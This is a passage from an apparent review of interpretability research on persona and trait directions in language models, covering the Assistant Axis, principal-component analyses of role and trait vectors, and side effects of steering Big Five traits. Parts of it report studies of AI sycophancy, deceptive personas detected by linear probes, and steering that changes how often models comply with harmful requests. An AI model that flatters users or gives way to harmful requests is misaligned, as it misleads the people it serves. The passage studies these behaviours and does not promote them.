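The researchers interpreted each component by the roles or traits most similar to its two ends. They could not compare components directly across models because each model has its own activation space. Instead, they measured how similar every role was to a component in each of two models, then calculated the correlation between the two lists of similarities.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Correlation between models |
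|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, 1 | Role-playing to assistant-like | Role-playing to assistant-like | Role-playing to assistant-like | Above 0.92 for every pair |
| Roles, 2 | Informal to systematic | Collective to individual | Collective to individual | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma |
| Roles, 3 | Solitary to relational | Empathetic to blunt | Passionate to robotic | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near 0 with Gemma |
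| Traits, 1 | Calm to reactive | Calm to reactive | Agreeable to antagonistic | Above 0.81 for every pair |
| Traits, 2 | Understated to expansive | Analytical to intuitive | Analytical to intuitive | Above 0.70 for every pair |
| Traits, 3 | Flexible to imposing | Accessible to erudite | Accessible to erudite | Above 0.72 for every pair |

The first role component is by far the easiest to describe. In Llama, the roles at one end are ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard, and those at the other are interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer and consultant. Lu and colleagues are less sure about the third component and put question marks after their labels for it. They also note that they interpreted every component except the assistant-like one mainly qualitatively, and that checking those interpretations would require steering experiments.

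The first trait component matches less closely across models than the first role component does, but the second and third trait components match much more closely than the later role components. At least three trait axes therefore recur in models from three companies. This is evidence for several axes of character rather than one, although all three models were given the same trait list and prompts.

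### The default assistant's position and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues located the default assistant in persona space by projecting its average activation onto the top ten role components. For each component, they measured its distance from the nearer end of the range that the roles cover, as a fraction of that range, so 0 is the edge and 0.50 is the middle. The default assistant was extreme on the first component, with a distance of 0.03, and fairly average on the other nine, with distances between 0.27 and 0.50.

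This result led the team to define the Assistant Axis directly, without principal component analysis:

$$a_\ell = \bar{h}_{\ell,\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\bar{h}_{\ell,r}$$

Here *ℓ* is the layer, *R* is the set of fully played roles, and each *h̄* is an average activation over answers to the same 240 questions. The axis points from the average role towards the default assistant.

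At the middle layer, the axis separating the assistant from the average role had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first role component in all three models, and the similarity was above 0.60 at every layer. A similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, which is very close for two directions in thousands of dimensions. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so at that value only about half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component. The rest lies in directions that also separate the assistant from the average role but are not the main way roles differ.

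An Assistant Axis can be computed for any model, because it is the difference between two averages. The first component resembles this axis in some models but not in others. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size as Llama 3.3 70B, the first role component did not clearly distinguish assistant-like roles, and the default assistant did not lie at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means to anyone who wants to reproduce their work on another model.

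Descriptions of the research sometimes treat the Assistant Axis and the leading component of persona space as the same thing. Anthropic, which makes Claude and supported the study through its fellowship programme, calls the leading component the "Assistant Axis" in its summary for general readers. Lu and colleagues also called the axis the leading component in their original abstract. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 conference version, they say only that there is an Assistant Axis in the models' activation space.

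### How a leading component can coexist with distinct traits

A large first component does not imply that characters differ mainly in one way, as a small example shows.

Suppose ten trait vectors of length 1 share one axis. Five have a component of +0.6 on it, and five have −0.6. Each vector also has a component of 0.8 on an axis of its own, so its squared length is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Any two vectors have only the shared axis in common, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if they are on the same side and −0.36 if they are on opposite sides. Every pair is therefore about 69 degrees from lying along the same line. Someone who looked only at the angles would say that the ten traits are largely distinct.

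Principal component analysis gives a different impression. The squared lengths of the ten vectors add up to 10. The average vector is 0 on the shared axis, because the two sides cancel, and 0.08 on each private axis, so subtracting it reduces the total to 9.36.

The first component points along the sum of the five positive vectors minus the sum of the five negative ones. This combined vector is 6 on the shared axis and ±0.8 on each private axis, so its length is √(36 + 6.4), or about 6.51. Each of the ten vectors has a projection of magnitude 4.24/6.51 = 0.65 onto this direction. The squared projections add up to 4.24, which is 45% of the total of 9.36. The remaining 5.12 is divided equally among eight other components, with 7% each.

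A chart of these components would show one tall bar, for the dominant axis that the traits share, followed by eight short ones. Knowing a trait's position on that axis still leaves most of the trait unspecified, because 64% of each vector's squared length is not shared with the other vectors.

With 240 vectors like those in the example, each combining one shared axis with a separate peculiarity, the first component would hold 36% of the variance. The rest would be spread evenly over 238 others, and it would take 127 components to reach 70%. The real trait vectors reach 70% with 4 components in Gemma and Qwen and 7 in Llama, so they must have several axes in common. Near-synonyms account for some of this, since the list contains both "flippant" and "irreverent", and both "poetic" and "metaphorical".

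Another way to count dimensions is the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

where *λ* is the variance along each component. If the variance is equal on *k* components and zero on the rest, the ratio is *k*. For the ten vectors it is 4.1, which is a fair summary of one large component and eight small ones. The ratio depends on a model's training as well as on the list of characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3 with extra training on insecure code used fewer effective directions to represent the same set of persona prompts, although this rests on a single training run.

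### How the choice of roles affects the first component

Principal components depend on which vectors go into the analysis. If a list contains many office jobs and many mythical creatures, the difference between them is likely to dominate the first component. This component is highly correlated across Gemma, Qwen and Llama, but all three models played the same roles, so the correlation does not rule out an effect of the list.

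Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, kept the 240 questions but changed the roles. They chose 75 positions in society at five levels, from individuals up to nations and global bodies. Their examples are a worried parent, a community organizer, a hospital administrator, a central bank governor and a World Bank president. With five prompts for each role, they collected 90,000 answers per model.

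In Qwen3-8B, the first component explained 52.6% of the variance and ordered the roles by social scale. It had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the direction obtained by subtracting the average of the two lowest levels from the average of the two highest. This alignment is much closer than the one between the Assistant Axis and its first component. The default assistant was between the two ends, nearest to the third level in Qwen3-8B and the fourth in Llama-3.1-8B.

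The team also repeated the analysis at the middle of the network in Qwen3-32B, one of the three models in the original study. The first component still followed social scale, with a similarity of 0.98, and explained 46% of the variance. The default assistant was nearest to the third level. Since the model and questions were the same as in the original study, the change in the leading component must come mainly from the roles and the prompts that introduce them.

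The social scale and the Assistant Axis are different directions. The cosine similarity between them was 0.23 in one of the two smaller models and 0.35 in the other. When Qin and colleagues removed the Assistant direction from the role vectors, the order of the roles along the social scale hardly changed.

It may instead be related to the second role component that Lu and colleagues found in Qwen and Llama, which runs from hive and swarm to teenager and amateur. If so, changing the list would have moved an existing axis from second place to first. The match is uncertain because a swarm and a World Bank president are collective in quite different senses.

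Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used much narrower lists of personas because they wanted to detect specific harmful behaviours. For deception, they compared eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, with seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and included the default assistant. For sycophancy, they used five personas on each side. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first component separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones for both behaviours. This is almost inevitable when the personas form two opposed groups.

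More interestingly, the default assistant lay near the harmless group. Its position towards one end of the first component therefore isn't enough to show that the component measures assistant-likeness. The component could equally measure honesty, if the roles differ mostly in honesty and the assistant is honest.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete and may miss some dimensions of persona. They are somewhat reassured that a small number of components explains most of the variation, but this is weak evidence because the number depends on how varied the list is. The 75 social roles also vary along only a few dimensions, with a participation ratio of 3.4 in Qwen3-8B, yet there is no reason to expect them to cover the difference between a consultant and a ghost.

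### Fully and partly played roles

Mixing "fully" and "somewhat" vectors creates a separate difficulty. There were only 275 roles, so at least 188 appear twice among Qwen's 463 vectors. The minimum is 173 for Gemma and 102 for Llama. The two vectors for a role represent the same character but differ in whether the model still presents itself as an AI.

Suppose the vectors for fully played roles are all at 0 on some axis and those for partly played roles are all at 2, with equal numbers of each. The average is 1 and every vector is 1 away from it, so the variance along the axis is 1. Principal component analysis could well rank this axis first, even though no two fully played roles differ on it. The axis would measure how fully the model plays a role, regardless of which role it is.

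Some evidence suggests that the first component contains an effect of this kind. For a later experiment, Lu and colleagues selected 50 roles near the assistant end, including researcher, debugger and lawyer, because the models typically adopted them while still identifying as an AI. Roles near the assistant end are thus more like the assistant's usual work than ghosts and bards are, and the models also play them less completely.

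The number of components fits the same explanation. Llama has the fewest roles that must appear twice, and it needs 19 components to reach 70% of the variance. Gemma and Qwen have more such roles and need only 4 and 8 components. If the partly played roles add a large shared difference, they would concentrate the variance in fewer components. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and these three differ in many other ways.

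The Assistant Axis avoids part of the problem because its definition uses only fully played roles. But it compares these with default answers, which involve no role-play, so the axis combines the assistant's particular character with the difference between playing a role and not playing one.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) built a cleaner set of vectors. It followed the same protocol with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct but kept only answers that the judge considered fully in role, with at least 50 for each of the 275 roles. If the assistant-like component shrank or disappeared in a principal component analysis of vectors like these, that would show that it depended on the partly played roles.

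### How much the trait results help

Repeating the analysis with traits removes the partly played roles altogether. Lu and colleagues used the usual method of opposing prompts and kept a trait if at least ten pairs differed by 50 points or more on the judge's scale, which left 239 traits for Gemma and all 240 for the other two models. Subtracting the negative side from the positive should also cancel any general effect of following instructions about character.

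The first component runs from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. The researchers take this as further evidence that resemblance to the assistant is prominent in how the models represent character.

In Gemma, the first component is strongly linked to the assistant. The five traits most similar to the model's default activation (calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate and conscientious) are also the five at the component's calm end. In Llama, three of the five match. In Qwen, none do, although "meticulous" on one list is close in meaning to "methodical" on the other. The default assistant has no obvious position among the trait vectors, because each trait vector is a difference between two averages.

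Departure from ordinary behaviour could still produce the first trait component. For "bitter", the positive prompt produces bitter answers and the negative prompt produces more or less ordinary ones. For "calm", the positive prompt produces answers close to the model's usual manner, and the negative prompt produces agitated ones. Suppose ordinary answers score 0 on theatricality, and bitter and agitated answers both score 1. The vector for "bitter" then scores 1 − 0 = 1 on theatricality, and the vector for "calm" scores 0 − 1 = −1. They are at opposite ends of the axis only because "calm" describes the model's usual manner and "bitter" describes a departure from it.

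The trait results therefore resolve only the narrow form of the objection about partly played roles. The first component does not depend on vectors from answers in which the model was half in character, but it may still measure distance from the default. That distance is the right quantity for checking whether a model is behaving as its usual self, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how the model distinguishes one character from another.

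The trait results do not help show whether the findings depend on the choice of list, because Lu and colleagues drew up the role and trait lists with the same model. Geng and colleagues' trait list came from a different source. Its large first component supports the claim that traits share a component, but not the claim that this component represents resemblance to the assistant.

### Breaking the assistant into features

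All of these analyses describe the assistant by a single average activation. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) examined what such an average might contain. It used sparse autoencoders, the single-model counterpart of two-model crosscoders, to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of about 65,000 per layer.

The researchers collected 42,500 short outputs from Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with 34 layers, in three settings. In the first, the default assistant replied to emotional messages. In the second, the model replied to similar messages as one of four personas: a CD store janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot, and a dog called Poppy. In the third, the model wrote a story about a character.

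They looked for features that were active in many of the outputs, varied between settings or personas, and did not depend on the exact wording of the prompt. They then steered the model with each candidate in both directions and had another model describe the effect. This left 108 features at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. Of these, 15 made other speakers more like the assistant, and they did so in three distinct ways:

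| Class | Effect of strengthening the feature | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summoning | The model comments, as the assistant, on how it would play the role or write the story | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Traits | The character keeps its identity but acquires assistant habits, such as offering help or validating feelings | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Nature | The character describes itself as an AI, a language model or Gemma | 3 | 1 | 1 |

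As a control, the team ran the same steering test on 150 random directions, and none produced any of the three effects. This suggests that the effects do not result from just any strong steering, although their labels depend partly on a judge model and on the researchers' own reading of the outputs.

Many of the same features were active during role-play. On average, the trait features were active in 82% of the default assistant's outputs and 57% of the personas' outputs. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of outputs for the assistant and for every persona, including the dog. A feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of outputs, depending on the persona. In stories, the trait and nature features were almost always inactive, except for the artificial-system feature.

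Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of assistant features and adds others of its own, while a character in a story lacks this core. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, using autoencoders that another group had trained. A model that plays a ghost, at the far end of the Assistant Axis, may therefore be a long way from the average default activation and still have many assistant features active.

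The study also bears on whether the degree of role-taking is separate from character. Two features at layer 9 acted roughly like a switch for what the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. One was active in 8% of the default assistant's outputs and more than 90% of each persona's outputs. The other was active in 4% of the default assistant's outputs and nearly all outputs for three of the personas, but only 45% of the English teacher's. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model sounded like an assistant trying to portray a character.

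These features differ from those that give each persona its tone and subject matter, such as "gritty" for the janitor or "childlike" for the dog. A difference of means between default answers and fully played roles would presumably include both kinds. This supports the suspicion that the Assistant Axis partly measures immersion. It also suggests that immersion is real in the model, not just a product of mixing two sorts of role vector.

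The evidence comes from only four personas, emotional messages and outputs of 50 tokens, in models much smaller than those in the original mapping study. Different thresholds would have changed the number of features in each class, but the finding that assistant-likeness has separable parts does not depend on the exact counts and appears in how the personas compare. Of the four, the English teacher is closest to the default assistant in tone and subject matter, while the factory robot is closest in the features for the assistant's own traits and nature. A single axis can't represent both kinds of resemblance because it can rank the two personas only one way.

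## What happens to other traits when one is steered

Steering a model towards one trait usually changes others. In the experiment with the largest side effects, a second trait often changed as much as the steered one, even after the researchers had made the two traits' directions exactly orthogonal. In other experiments, side effects were at most a fifth as large as the main effect. Much of this difference comes from how strongly the researchers steered, which traits they compared and how they scored the answers.

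### Steering the Big Five one at a time

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct along Big Five directions, which they built from texts high and low in each trait, as in the group's 2025 study. For each trait, they pushed the model up and down by equal amounts and asked it interview questions adapted from a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The effect on a trait is its rating after the upward push minus its rating after the downward push, so it can be at most 4.

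| Trait steered | Llama: effect on that trait | Llama: largest side effect | Ministral: effect on that trait | Ministral: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 3.3 | 3.3 (agreeableness) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.2 | −2.0 (neuroticism) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.1 | 3.3 (agreeableness) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 2.7 | −3.3 (neuroticism) |
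| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 0.7 | −1.2 (extraversion) |

Steering openness in Llama changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. In eight of the ten cases, the largest side effect was at least as big as the intended effect.

When steering increased openness, it also increased conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and reduced neuroticism. All five changes are in the direction that people generally consider desirable, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026). Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering openness moves the model along a broader social axis.

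### Making the directions orthogonal

The directions for these traits overlap, which might explain the side effects. To test this, Bhandari and colleagues replaced the five directions with five that were at right angles, using a symmetric method that changes all of them as little as possible. The largest cosine similarity between any two fell below 0.00000001. They then repeated the experiment. Each row of this table gives the effects of steering one trait in Llama with the orthogonal directions:

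| Trait steered | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | 2.78 | 2.44 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | 2.89 | −1.11 | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −0.38 | 3.00 | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −2.50 | −1.63 | 3.25 | −1.38 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 2.90 |

The results are much closer to a single axis, which would make every row a multiple of the others, than to independent effects, which would leave every number off the diagonal near 0. The single pattern of changes that best fits all five rows, found by singular value decomposition, accounts for 88% of the sum of the squared effects (94% for Ministral), compared with 20% for five independent effects of equal size.

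Most of the remainder in Llama is a contrast between extraversion and conscientiousness. Steering the model to be more conscientious made it less extraverted. Because both traits are desirable, a single axis from bad to good personality can't produce this result.

Orthogonal directions steered the intended traits about as strongly as the originals did, whereas in the group's 2025 study they were much less effective. However, they reduced fluency this time. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down.

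Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits share components that the model needs for fluent writing. The evidence for this is limited because they took the original fluency scores from their previous study, and because fluency fell about as much when they removed only part of the overlap (leaving cosine similarities of up to 0.466) as when they removed all of it.

The side effects survived partly because the new directions were close to the old ones. By the paper's measure, they retained between 0.83 and 0.94 of the original signal. If this measure is a cosine, as its values suggest, each new direction was about 20 to 34 degrees from the old one.

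How the directions are made orthogonal matters too. The team also tried a sequential method, which takes the directions in order and removes from each one whatever it shares with those before it. In Llama, the resulting agreeableness direction changed agreeableness by 2.67, openness by 1.89 and each of the other traits by 1.00 or less, a clear improvement on the symmetric version. But the conscientiousness and extraversion directions pointed the wrong way, so steering up along either one lowered its trait by about 3 points. In Ministral, the sequential agreeableness direction still had large effects on extraversion and neuroticism.

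### Why orthogonal directions can have overlapping effects

Directions at right angles to each other can still have overlapping effects on behaviour. A short derivation shows why for networks with several layers in general, but none of these steering studies measured the matrix it uses.

Suppose that *a* is the activation at the layer where researchers steer, and *y* is the list of trait scores for the resulting answer. The later layers, and the judge, turn *a* into *y*. For a small push Δ*a*, the change in the scores is approximately

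$$\Delta y \approx J\,\Delta a$$

Each entry of the matrix *J* is the change in one trait score per unit of change in one activation number. Take an activation with two numbers and a model with two traits, and let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. A push along the first changes the trait scores by (3, 2), and a push along the second changes them by (2, 3). Each push therefore has a side effect two-thirds as large as its main effect. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes is nonetheless 12/13, or about 0.92.

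For any two directions *v* and *w*, the overlap between their effects is

$$(Jv)\cdot(Jw) = v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,w$$

This is 0 for every orthogonal pair only if *JᵀJ* is a multiple of the identity matrix, which would mean the later layers weighted every direction equally and never mixed them. Nothing in a language model's training requires this.

Changing only the first trait in this example requires pushing along (3, −2), which changes the scores by (5, 0). Pushing along (−2, 3) changes only the second trait. These two directions have independent effects, but they are far from orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.92. Making directions orthogonal corrects for the angle between them but does not account for *J*.

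The reverse can happen as well. With

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

a push along (1, 0) changes the scores by (1, 0), and a push along (0.6, 0.8) changes them by (0, 0.8). The directions have a similarity of 0.6 and no side effects at all. Cosine tables therefore can't predict the side effects of steering unless one also knows *J*. The approximation also holds only for small pushes, because *J* itself changes as the activation moves.

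*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives an example from real models of separate directions with a shared effect. It steered a Gemma model and a Qwen model with vectors for whole roles, such as skeptic and judge, that had low cosine similarity with the usual sycophancy direction. The best role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the sycophancy direction did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, by a measure based on the model's answer probabilities. The paper cautions that low cosine similarity does not show that the two kinds of vector work through different mechanisms, and the derivation implies the same.

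### Thirteen models and the Big Two

Results from two models of similar size may not hold for others. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) tested 13 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed each direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on 500 short first-person statements expressing a trait, such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness, and on 500 expressing its opposite. They then searched for the layer and steering strength that changed the trait most while keeping the text fluent.

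They then increased the strength from zero to this best value in ten equal steps and measured all five traits at each step. The model had up to 64 tokens to say what it would do in everyday situations. For these measurements, they used a small classifier for each trait instead of a language-model judge.

The steered traits changed almost linearly. A linear fit explained at least 85% of the variance in 89% of the 130 cases (13 models, five traits and two steering directions). The other traits also changed, but less linearly, and only 41% of their 520 trends met the same standard.

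Blas and colleagues summarise the side effects in a leakage score, which they describe as the average movement of the other traits per unit of movement in the steered trait. It was 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B, for example. But their formula averages correlations, so it measures whether traits move together, not how far each one moves. If agreeableness rises steadily from 1 to 5 while openness rises steadily from 3.00 to 3.04, the correlation is 1, even though openness hardly changes. The score therefore can't support their statement that steering affects the intended trait most strongly.

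Their data selection makes the score even harder to interpret. They kept only trends for which a linear fit explained at least 75% of the variance. Any two such trends must have a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, however little either trait moves. They then averaged the correlations for steering up and steering down before dropping the sign. When both were available, the result could be below 0.5 only if the two had opposite signs, which happens when a side trait rises whichever way the main trait is steered. A leakage score of 0.4 may therefore indicate inconsistent side effects more than small ones.

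They also compared the signs of these correlations with those in people. The Big Five factors are not fully independent in humans, and some psychologists group them into two broader factors, known as the Big Two. Stability, roughly the tendency to keep one's goals, emotions and relationships in order, combines conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism. Plasticity, roughly the tendency to explore, combines extraversion and openness.

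This model predicts the sign of the correlation for four pairs of traits. A case counted as a match only if every available correlation for the pair had the predicted sign, regardless of which trait the team steered or in which direction.

| Pair | Predicted relation | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Rise together | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Move in opposite directions | 9 |
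| Extraversion and openness | Rise together | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Move in opposite directions | 1 |

Altogether, 24 of the 52 cases (46%) matched, and no model matched on all four pairs. Matching all four is a strict test, since random signs would do so only one time in 16. Blas and colleagues suggest that the mismatches may reflect a gap between what models learn and human psychology. The results partly resemble the human pattern, mostly because of agreeableness.

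Even a perfect match would not have shown that models have two broad factors. A single axis from bad to good personality predicts the same four signs, because all of the pairs are within stability or within plasticity. Only pairs that cross the groups, such as agreeableness and openness, can distinguish the two possibilities. In the orthogonal table for Llama-3-8B, steering agreeableness raised openness by 2.89, which fits a single axis better, but steering extraversion hardly affected conscientiousness, which is more consistent with two factors.

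That table and the one for Ministral both have all four signs that the Big Two model predicts. The scoring method may explain why these models match when none of the 13 do. Bhandari and colleagues subtract the low rating from the high one, so a large change in the predicted direction can hide a small change in the wrong direction. Blas and colleagues examined steering up and steering down separately and counted any wrong sign as a failure.

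### Why the size of the side effects varies

*PERSONA* reports much smaller side effects. Its main test used the "nervous" vector in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how careless the model became, because the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.601:

| Multiple of the "nervous" vector | Nervous score (0–100) | Careless score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
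| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

Between no steering and the strongest setting, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, so the side effect was 18% of the main effect. The paper cites this as evidence that side effects stay below 20%, but the same calculation at the middle setting gives 24%. Both figures are far smaller than one might expect from a similarity of 0.6.

**Choice of traits.** The 18% figure is for one pair of traits. The same paper found that adding the "inventive" vector raised inventiveness by 25.1 points and carelessness by 0.7, and lowered nervousness by 0.2. In Llama-3-8B, by contrast, openness and neuroticism had the largest side effect in the table. Bhandari and colleagues measured all the pairs and reported the largest side effect for each trait, which gives higher numbers than testing one or two pairs.

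A model that is already calm can't become much calmer. Qwen scored only 13.0 out of 100 for nervousness before any steering, so adding inventiveness could not lower it much. Subtracting openness might make the same model anxious, and Bhandari and colleagues included such downward steering in their results. They also steered strongly enough that most of their main effects were around 3 points out of a possible 4. Once a trait is near the end of its scale, stronger steering can still increase the side effects but not the main effect, so the two become similar in size.

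Questionnaires with fixed answer scales add other problems. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models shift their Big Five answers towards the desirable ends, and more so when told the questions come from a personality survey. If steering made a model more or less inclined to do this, all five scores would move together. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) tested 56 models and found five that gave the same number for every item, even when items had opposite meanings. The steering results here come from written answers, which avoid these problems but need someone or something to score them.

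A rater who thinks well of someone overall tends to rate that person higher on unrelated qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the definition to Edward Thorndike in 1920. If a steered model sounds warm and capable, a judge may rate it as more open, more conscientious and less neurotic without separate evidence for each trait.

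The decimals in the Llama table suggest that this risk was high. The values are all multiples of 1/10 in the openness row, 1/9 in the conscientiousness and agreeableness rows, and 1/8 in the other two rows. The denominators match the number of questions about each trait in the standard 44-item Big Five Inventory. So when the researchers steered openness, they probably scored neuroticism from ten answers to questions about openness, which would contain little direct evidence of anxiety.

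Language-model judges seem to show a real but moderate halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined how such judges score several qualities of the same essay. After a statistical model accounted for essay quality, the errors in a judge's scores for different qualities still had an average correlation of 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. On essays that two trained people had also scored, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the person with the stronger one.

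Correlations of this size would inflate side effects, but alone they seem too small to make a side effect as large as the main effect. Judging essays is also a different task from judging character. One precaution is to have the judge score one quality at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests.

Other common checks do not rule out a halo. *PERSONA* compared its judge with three human experts and found an average correlation of 0.91, but the experts rated each answer only on the steered trait, so the comparison could not reveal a halo. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 often rated people "high" on personality traits and rarely "low". Subtracting a low rating from a high one would remove a constant bias of this sort, but not a halo.

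Some evidence of linked traits does not depend on a judge. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) prompted models to show particular traits, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about situations. Agreeableness was strongly opposed to narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which rose together. Psychologists find the same relations in people, though weaker, and the paper suggests that the explicit prompts may have exaggerated them in the models. The classifiers in the study of 13 models did not rely on a judge's general impression either, though statements about different traits may use similar words. Judge bias can therefore explain part of the side effects, but probably not all.

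### Sycophancy, hallucination and refusal

The Big Five allow comparison with people, but side effects on safety matter more in practice. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used five steering methods to reduce refusals, hallucination or demographic bias in three models, then measured the effects on many other behaviours. Sycophancy and other social behaviours were among the most affected, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average.

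The side effects of steering varied by model and method. Steering against one form of hallucination made Gemma-2-2B agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B with right-leaning ones. In Llama, two methods aimed at the same form of hallucination had opposite effects on a second form. We would expect more consistent results from a fixed axis of character.

Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition might explain why steering one trait changes others. On this hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features must overlap, and steering one also affects others. They present this only as a possibility that fits their results, since they did not identify the overlapping features.

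Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that persona vectors can affect refusal. They tested a method that adds a trait vector while a model trains on examples of that trait, using three models and training data for hallucination or sycophancy. The vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the model less to produce it, and the trait should be weaker once the vector is removed.

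When the method targeted hallucination, it changed refusal much more than hallucination itself. At the strongest setting, the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above in every model. Most of the change in refusal occurred at settings where hallucination was still above 96%.

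One plausible reason is that training on the hallucination data teaches a model to answer when it should decline. Llama complied with 61% of the harmful requests after training on this data without steering, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Adding the vector may mostly have prevented this damage. For sycophancy, Tang and colleagues found only small effects on refusal, and their direction often differed between tests. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences for hallucination are large and appear in all three models.

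Whether a trait is desirable does not reliably predict how steering toward it affects safety. *PERSONA* reports that steering Qwen2.5-7B to be more inventive raised the success rate of harmful requests from 25.3% to 29.8%, while making it more nervous lowered the rate to 21.1%. Both changes are the opposite of what we would expect if all desirable traits lay on one axis with safety. The differences are small, though, and could partly be noise.

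Steering against sycophancy can make a model less willing to agree even when agreement is right. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), such steering reduced agreement with factual statements by 20%. The paper suggests that the steering direction may encode disagreement in general and could partly activate the model's tendency to refuse. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that the direction for giving in to pressure was aligned with the one for accepting good evidence, so suppressing the first often suppressed the second.

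But these behaviours can sometimes be separated. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattering praise, and steering along each one mostly changed only that behaviour. The directions for the two kinds of agreement overlapped in early layers but separated in later ones. In Qwen3-30B, steering at layer 46 was also selective on a set of 2,451 test questions. Whether two traits appear linked may therefore depend on which layer is steered, which fits the derivation, since *J* is different at every layer.

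### Attention heads shared by several traits

Several traits might change together partly because they pass through the same parts of a model. Izawa and colleagues found that three attention heads contribute most to the directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and that these heads affect behaviour. They told Qwen to show a trait and then set the output of that trait's most important heads to zero, starting with those in layer 20 and continuing in two other layers. The trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge remained stable. Removing random heads did not have this effect. Steering through any one of the three heads strengthened the traits, but the most influential head varied by trait.

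These experiments show that the traits share components, but steering one trait may not change another, because the same head can send different signals for evil and for sycophancy. Izawa and colleagues scored the steered trait and the model's general abilities, but didn't check whether steering evil through these heads also changed sycophancy.

The heads might also matter for every trait because they carry descriptions of character from the system prompt, which then shape the style of the answer. The study used system prompts to produce all the traits and again in the removal experiment, so such heads would be important even if the traits had nothing else in common. The heads do not seem to carry all instructions, because removing those in layer 20 did not lower the model's score on an instruction-following test.

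The three heads are only part of the mechanism. Steering through them gave the best balance between a strong trait and coherent text in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. In Llama, adding evil, sycophancy or hallucination worked better in the residual stream just after a layer's attention block. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the important heads were spread over several layers.

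## Steering two traits at once, and traits that do not respond

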